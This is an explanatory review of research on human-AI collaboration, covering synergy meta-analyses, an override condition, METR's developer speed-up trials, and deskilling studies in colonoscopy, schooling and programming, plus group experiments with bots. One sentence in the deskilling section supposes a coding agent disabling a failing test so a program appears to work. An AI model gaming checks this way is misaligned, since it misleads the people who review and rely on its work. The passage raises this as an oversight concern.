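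AI agents did nearly all the work of this review, following a plan that Vaccaro and colleagues had registered in advance. The search began with 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent expanded the list to 15,495 by following citations forwards and backwards from every paper that qualified. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another agent read those in full, kept 420, and copied out the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

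Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an auditing agent they built on a different company's model checked a separate 30 at each stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. These results are encouraging, but 30 papers is a small sample. By the formula that gives the highest plausible risk in a small implant trial, finding no faulty papers among 30 is compatible with faults in nearly 10% of all the papers.

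The studies themselves are a bigger source of doubt. More than 90% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular office or hospital. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains from AI, which can happen when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished. Without the outliers, the pair's gain over people alone falls from 0.53 to 0.45, and its shortfall against the better partner shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against the pair, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores.

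The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so most of the models tested are far behind current ones and probably several generations older than the agents that read the papers. The pooled results also don't measure how working with AI affects people's own skills, which would require testing people without the AI afterwards.

An earlier meta-analysis, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, found the same overall pattern. It covered 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the lack of synergy is not limited to the older systems.

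### What goes with better results

In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The pair beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Pairs also lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, though the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which the person may be better at, with routine filling-in, which the AI can do. In a decision task, both partners usually do the whole job, and the person then has to choose between two complete answers.

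The newer data only partly match the 2024 findings. As expected, AI helped people most when it was the stronger partner. But when the person was stronger, pairs did not beat people alone by a wide margin. The most hopeful finding of 2024, that a strong person with a weaker AI does better than either alone, has therefore not clearly carried over to generative AI.

Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is the most useful lead in the new review, because only three of the experiments in the 2024 data had divided the work in advance. It is still tentative, since Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

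### When overruling the AI helps

Some simple algebra shows why synergy is rare when the AI proposes an answer and the person accepts or replaces it. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The person corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the AI's right answers. The AI alone is right in a share 1 − e of cases, and for the pair the share is

(1 − e) + e × c − (1 − e) × f

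The pair therefore beats the AI only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The override condition is that the person must fix the AI's mistakes more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. An AI that is usually right gives the person many more chances to make a harmful change than a helpful one.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. For the pair to do better than the AI alone, the share of errors the person corrects (c) must be more than four times the share of right answers they overturn (f). Someone who corrects half of the errors and overturns a tenth of the right answers gains 10 cases and loses 8, so the pair gets two more cases right than the AI would alone. If the same person overturns 15% of the right answers, they lose 12 cases, and the pair gets two fewer right. That person would probably still believe they were needed, because they would remember the errors they caught.

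The condition becomes stricter for a person who cannot tell which answers are wrong. Suppose they replace some of the AI's answers at random with their own, and their own are right a share h of the time whether or not the AI is right. Then c is proportional to h, f is proportional to 1 − h, and the condition reduces to

h > 1 − e

In other words, the person has to be more accurate than the AI. Even then, the pair's score is a mixture of the two separate scores, so it can't exceed the better one. The pair can score higher than both partners only if the person has some idea of where the AI goes wrong.

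In the experiment with fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, which Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each task. For the pair to match it, the share of the AI's errors that people corrected had to be at least 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they overturned. With birds, the pair reached 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures, or 63%, and more if they also overturned any right answers. With hotel reviews, the pair reached only 69%. If people corrected 8 of the 27 errors in every 100 reviews, for example, they must have overturned 12 right answers. People were better than the AI at birds and worse at reviews, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that being good at a task also helps people judge when to trust the AI.

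Professionals sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI. The radiologists corrected too few of these errors, and their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so access to the predictions did not improve their average performance. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors GPT-4 to help with diagnosis. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

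A more accurate AI can also make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a good AI read applications less closely and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In terms of the override condition, the better AI had a lower e but also lowered c.

The override condition counts all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor who raises many false alarms and catches a few extra tumours may make the pair less accurate but safer. The condition also assumes that the AI gives a finished answer, which it may not do when people can talk to it.

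### Conversation and one-way advice

A person talking with an AI can ask what a term means, object to one step or supply a missing fact, so the pair may reach an answer that neither would have found alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found evidence of this by re-analysing data that Chang and colleagues (2025) had collected from 667 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone. They then answered nine more with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned ten cents for each right answer.

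People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Pairs with either model showed synergy, meaning they beat both the person and the model working alone, even though Llama alone did worse than people alone. The models were 32 points apart when working alone but only about six points apart when working with a person, so comparing their solo scores would have greatly exaggerated the difference between them as partners.

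Riedl and Weidmann have two good reasons to think that people did more than copy the AI's answers. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. And where both partners would probably have been wrong alone, pairs were right 4.6 percentage points more often than if they had always gone with the partner who was more accurate on that question. Some of the gain may still come from copying, because a model that fails a question in a standard test may get it right when a user words it differently. But the user's wording would then have led to the right answer, and a test of the model alone would miss that contribution.

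Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether working with AI is a separate skill. Their statistical model gives each question a difficulty and each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. This model, which gives each person one ability alone and another with AI, predicted answers not used to fit it better than a model with one ability per person. The two abilities had a correlation of only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the best people alone were likely but not certain to be the best with AI. Three questions give only a rough measure of what someone can do alone, which makes the two abilities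 hard to compare. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation rose to 0.64, so working with AI may still be partly a separate skill.

Weaker participants gained most from AI. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it. Part of this reduction comes from the test, since someone who already gets nearly every multiple-choice question right can't improve much.

The second skill may involve keeping track of what the AI knows and can do. People whose messages showed that they were doing this did better with AI, but were not clearly better alone. Language models rated the messages for this, and their ratings agreed moderately well with those of human raters. But a clear and detailed message might earn a high rating and also get a better reply simply because it is clear and detailed. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they have not shown that keeping track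 of the AI's knowledge causes the improvement.

For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of short texts or answered questions from a law-school admissions test. Participants saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. On average the pairs did better than either partner alone, but nearly all the gain came from following the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The pairs achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew which partner to believe. On the law-school questions, their advantage over the better partner also disappeared once Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the chance that other questions of the same kind might have given a different result.

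This comparison makes conversation look much better than one-way advice, but the two datasets also differ in their participants, tasks and AI systems. A cleaner experiment would use one model and randomly assign people either to talk to it or only to read its advice. The 2026 meta-analysis also suggests caution. It covers only generative AI, which people can usually talk to, and its human-AI pairs still did worse on average than the better partner alone.

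### Finding out when the AI is wrong

Another possible reason for the poor results is that experiments rarely let people find out when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and weren't told the right answers. They could hardly discover that the AI was, say, reliable on sparrows but unreliable on gulls.

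Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback about the right answers. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. In experiments where the AI explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing until people have seen a few such explanations fail. This difference may help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no difference overall.

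In the override condition, feedback should raise c and lower f. The evidence for this is still thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from just 24 comparisons, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies that had published every individual answer, that people learned to follow the better-performing AI over time, but only when something about the cases gave them a clue to when it was right.

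Many jobs offer little feedback of this kind. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. An employer could provide feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the daily work, which would also show how often staff catch the AI's errors.

### Consultants as "centaurs" and "cyborgs"

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. They then set realistic business tasks, which are closer to most jobs than short questions with known answers. According to Margondai and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on tasks that suited it. On a task just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage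 points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

The word "jagged" in the title means that the boundary of what AI does well does not match human ideas of difficulty. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it, which makes the two kinds of task hard to tell apart. The consultants were skilled and were doing familiar kinds of work, but many still relied on the AI and reached a wrong answer they would probably have avoided alone.

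Dell'Acqua and colleagues also described two styles of working, which they called "centaur" and "cyborg". Consultants in the centaur style divided the work with GPT-4, so they might analyse the figures themselves and have it draft the memo. Consultants in the cyborg style went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, for instance by starting a sentence, letting it finish the sentence and then correcting the result. The cyborg style resembles what Kees and Janus wanted from cyborgism, with a person steering at every step.

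Pairs in the 2026 meta-analysis did better when they divided the work, which offers some support for the centaur style. The consultants' trial cannot show which style is better, because the consultants chose their own. Someone who knows the subject well may find it easier to divide the work sensibly and may also get better results in any style. The trial mainly compared consultants with and without AI, so it measured augmentation but didn't show whether GPT-4 would have done as well by itself.

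AI has also helped the less experienced most in other workplaces. Margondai and colleagues cite gains of roughly 30% or more for new customer-support agents, and trials in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with junior developers gaining most. Experts working on something they know extremely well are at the other end of the scale.

### Experienced programmers

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has spent almost two years trying to measure how much AI speeds up such experts. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster.

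Many people have since cited the slowdown as a fact about AI, but a trial of 16 developers is too small to support that. The re-analysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials by other researchers might find, assuming that results vary as much as they do between trials in medicine and economics. They could plausibly find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. A slowdown was still more likely than a speed-up, with a probability of 66–79%. The developers' mistake about their own speed may be the more lasting lesson, because it gives a reason to doubt the many reports of large gains that rely on people's impressions.

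METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

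Both later figures suggest a speed-up, but METR does not trust them. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

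Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 80. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

METR therefore thinks that its later figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. That is likely, though a refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence than it seems. The developers in the first trial valued AI even while it was slowing them down, perhaps because it made the work less tiring. Agents also make it harder to measure how many hours each task took, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs.

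Because people increasingly refuse to work without AI, METR has tried other methods. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap is plausible, since AI makes it quick to build things a project hardly needs, such as an extra data dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers studied in 2025 had misjudged themselves, reported smaller gains than any other group. Some respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and METR concluded that those whose public work it could examine were exaggerating.

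Records of what people do with AI avoid the problem of self-report, but estimating time savings from them still involves guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which people had chosen to use the agent, and they depend on the model's guesses about work that nobody did by hand.

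Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption is easy to doubt because agents can write long programs where short ones would do.

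The latest attempt, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares people using two different AI models instead of people with and without AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back a task, so the design avoids the two worst problems of the second trial. It also uses much more recent models than most of the published experiments. But it shows only how much better the newer model is as a partner, not how much the person adds to either model.

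## Studies that take the AI away again

Someone who works with AI every day may get better or worse at the job or stay the same, and their results with the AI don't show which. To find out, researchers test people without AI, let them use it for a while and then test them without it again. They are looking for deskilling, the loss of ability at a task after a machine has taken over part of it.

A comparison group helps, because people also improve with practice and forget with time. Suppose a trainee scores 50 before using AI, 80 with it and 55 once it is gone, while a trainee who practises without AI goes from 50 to 65. The AI user has not lost any skill, but the effect of practising with AI rather than without it is

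(55 − 50) − (65 − 50) = −10 points

Deskilling can also make AI look more useful than it is. Measured augmentation rises when the person gets worse at working alone, even if the pair does no better than before.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill, because patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI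 was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations, or about one fewer patient in every 17.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. This was 2.9 percentage points higher than the doctors' unaided rate in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than their earlier unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by making only the first comparison, if using AI on some patients made doctors worse at examining the others.

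A change in the patients could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors find adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. Age can't explain much of the drop, because reducing the share of older patients by 5 percentage points would lower the detection rate by only about one point. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this would tend to raise the rate. Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The low detection rate on days with AI could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the AI did not help these doctors.

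The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. In a reply to letters about the study, three of its authors called it hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also treats the finding as an early signal from a single study.

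A Norwegian trial that removed the AI completely found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

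| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after the AI was removed almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, so there is little evidence that the AI taught them to see more. The results don't rule out deskilling either. Inexperienced doctors normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

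Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for the computer to mark something. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use AI. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit rather than lost an ability, and the habit might fade within weeks once they stopped using AI.

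But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also studied a hospital, this one in Japan, where only some rooms had AI, and found no decline in detection rates in the other rooms over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates stayed about the same. The study was not randomised, and other training could have made up for a loss over three years. Still, if working with AI always made experienced doctors a fifth worse without it, the decline should have been visible in this study.

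### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Randomised studies of people learning something new give clearer results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, or only textbooks and notes.

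Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice, but their exam results were statistically the same as the textbook group's, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

Suppose the textbook group scored 30 out of 100 in practice and 50 in the exam. The chatbot group would have scored 44 in practice and about 42 in the exam, and the tutor group 68 and about 50. The tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but did not teach them measurably more than a textbook did. Good scores while using AI are therefore a poor guide to how much pupils have learned, even when the AI does no harm.

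The experiment took place in one school, and the researchers assigned whole classes, so the evidence is weaker than if they had assigned a thousand pupils separately. The exam also came straight after practice, so it is unclear whether pupils who had worked through the problems themselves kept their advantage for months or lost it by the following week.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for making a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where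 Tamkin works. On average, people with the assistant learned less, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
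| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI. They ran into many errors and solved them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is also why the group without AI learned more. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more, with or without AI. A trial that randomly assigned some people to ask only about concepts would show whether doing so helps them learn.

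The overall comparison is also imprecise. With 26 people on each side, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because asking a chatbot a question at least requires some thought about the problem. Programmers have since moved to agents in large numbers, so this needs testing soon. It will not be easy to keep the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after an explicit warning.

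### Drivers who stopped taking turns

AI can also change how people treat each other. In an experiment by Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove small robotic cars in a repeated game where one driver had to give way to avoid a collision. The researchers varied whether the cars had automatic braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate, then followed the pairs after switching the assistance off (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, 2026).

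Without automatic steering, drivers tended to develop reciprocity, so someone who gave way in one round could expect the other driver to do so later. Drivers with automatic steering did not develop this reciprocity, even after the assistance was removed. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. A likely reason is that automatic steering removes the need to reach an understanding with the other driver, while automatic braking still leaves the two people to decide who goes first.

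These drivers are more like the programmers than the Polish doctors, because they failed to develop a habit rather than losing one they already had. They were also strangers playing a short game, whereas real drivers have years of experience with other people's manners on the road. Nobody knows whether a few months of automatic steering would undo the effects of that experience.

### Longer records and the problem of choice

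Newer studies cover longer periods or let people decide how much AI to use, which is more realistic but makes cause and effect harder to separate. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in users' practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who also took part in two elite competitions that ban AI. Competitors who had started in the AI era and shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI.

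The elite competitors may have used AI to practise more effectively. But anyone whose skills had suffered from relying on AI would probably have failed to qualify for these competitions. The results for ordinary users may be biased in the opposite direction, since people may turn to AI because they are improving slowly.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available on request only in the middle one. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after losing it. The same doubt applies here, because some of those who asked may already have been worse at puzzles. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) makes this point about doctors, who are likely to get more help from AI on harder cases. It recommends taking into account how well each doctor handles that type of case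 without AI.

### When people learn more with AI

AI can teach people if it explains the work instead of doing it for them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17%, and those without help gained 1.85%. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was too small to be reliable.

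This fits the Turkish results better than it seems to, because the people who gained little had no help at all, whereas the Turkish comparison group had textbooks, notes and a teacher's review of the topic. AI help may well be much better than nothing but no better than a good textbook. It would still be valuable for pupils who have neither a tutor nor a good textbook.

AI can also leave skills unchanged. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their extra ability when they stopped using it. That may be good enough for someone who will always have the AI and never needs to check its work.

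### Fallback skill and supervisory skill

Whether a lost skill matters depends on what people still need it for. People need fallback skills, such as finding a route without satellite navigation, only when the machine is unavailable. They need supervisory skills while the machine is running, to notice its mistakes. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors can safely shift their attention to other work if hospitals preserve the skills needed when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". These include both fallback skills, for when the AI is absent, and supervisory skills, for when it is misleading.

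A doctor who can spot an adenoma unaided can keep working when the AI system is down, and can also notice an adenoma that the AI has failed to mark. The Polish researchers reported detection rates with the AI on and off, but neither rate measures how well the doctors supervised it. To test that, they would have had to count how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught while it was on.

An organisation can often protect itself against the loss of a fallback skill by keeping a spare system or postponing work until the AI is back. The loss of a supervisory skill is harder to notice because everything still appears to work. In the earlier example of the override condition, a person who corrected 10 of an AI's errors and overturned 8 of its right answers raised the score from 80 to 82 out of 100. If that person's skill declined and they corrected only 7 errors while still overturning 8 right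 answers, the score would be 79, which is lower than the AI's score without the human check.

Deskilling bears on safety because people need skill to check an AI's work. If a coding agent disables a failing test so that a program appears to work, a programmer who can't debug may approve the result. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with such oversight in mind, so they tested debugging, code reading and understanding of concepts. They left out code writing so that syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less. The gap between people with and without AI was widest in debugging, although they had not planned this comparison. A second AI could check the first one's code, but it might miss the same errors, and someone would still have to decide which was right when they disagreed.

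Hamsa Bastani, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, similarly worries that pupils may never build the basic skills they would need to use AI well. This could go unnoticed for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, and much less about whether newcomers are acquiring them. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. But if a company's senior engineers learned to program before chatbots existed, the company could supervise its AI well today and struggle once they retire, even if none of them lost any skills.

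## Experiments with groups of people and machines

Results for human-AI pairs are a poor guide to how a larger group will do. One reason is that a group's results depend on who is connected to whom. A mistake by someone with one contact may go no further, while the same mistake by someone with fifty contacts can reach everyone. It also matters whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and a group follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right

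0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of the time. If all three go wrong on the same questions, it is right only 70% of the time. Testing each adviser separately would give the same scores in both cases.

Cui and Yasseri distinguish between pooling independent answers and working as a group whose members respond to each other. Interaction lets members build on each other's work, but it can also make their mistakes more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Lorenz and colleagues found that people who could see each other's estimates became more alike in their opinions, less accurate as a group and more confident.

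### Why slightly random bots helped

A machine can improve a group even if it is no better at the task than the people in it. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online and put them in networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. Players could see only their own and their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more if it finished sooner.

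In some sessions, bots (programs that play alongside people) took three of the 20 positions. Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds. Some bots always picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, while others followed this rule but chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or random positions.

Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots that made 10% of their choices at random, placed in the best-connected positions, solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. The bots helped about as much as fixing three players' colours in advance to match a known solution, although they had information only about their own neighbours in the network.

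Randomness helps because a group can get stuck when everyone is playing sensibly. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours and both are green. Each also has an orange neighbour and a purple neighbour, so neither can avoid a clash by changing colour. If Ann makes the apparent mistake of switching to orange, she stops clashing with Bob and starts clashing with her orange neighbour, Carol. Carol now has a reason to change, which she didn't have before, and if she has no purple neighbours, she can turn purple and end the conflict.

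Bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% randomness shortened the unresolvable clashes but caused more clashes overall. Only bots with 10% randomness in central positions reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the unresolvable ones, even between people who had no bot among their neighbours. People liked the bots less the more random they were, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would have led to the wrong choice.

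The evidence that the bots helped is good but not overwhelming. Shirado and Christakis compared nine kinds of bot session with the all-human sessions, and only one differed significantly (p = 0.015). If the bots made no difference and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one result that strong. Two other findings make luck a less likely explanation. In the all-human sessions, groups did best when their best-connected members made an occasional "wrong" choice. When another 340 people played with the helpful bots, this time knowing that these players were bots, the solution times were about the same.

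### When people know they are dealing with a bot

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found something different from that last result in a two-player game. Its 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each participant played with either a human or a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long-running defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest, which separated the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told about their partner.

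Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. Bots that passed as human did better than real people because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined. But participants who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This gap persisted throughout the game, even when the bot kept cooperating. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

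The bot also adjusted to its partners. When people defected, it lowered its target for earnings and did less to reach mutual cooperation. So people's initial prejudice against bots made the bot less cooperative.

This experiment tested pairs, but it also suggests when disclosure will do harm in groups. Yasseri and colleagues note that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means giving something up for the partner's benefit, and people may see little point in doing that for a bot. In the colouring game, everyone wanted the same result, so nobody had to give anything up for a machine.

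A third experiment fits this explanation. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which cooperation was costly. Some networks included bots that influenced which people were connected. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. The bots worked even when people knew they were bots, perhaps because most of the benefit of cooperating still went to other people. No one has tested this explanation directly by varying who benefits while keeping the bot the same.

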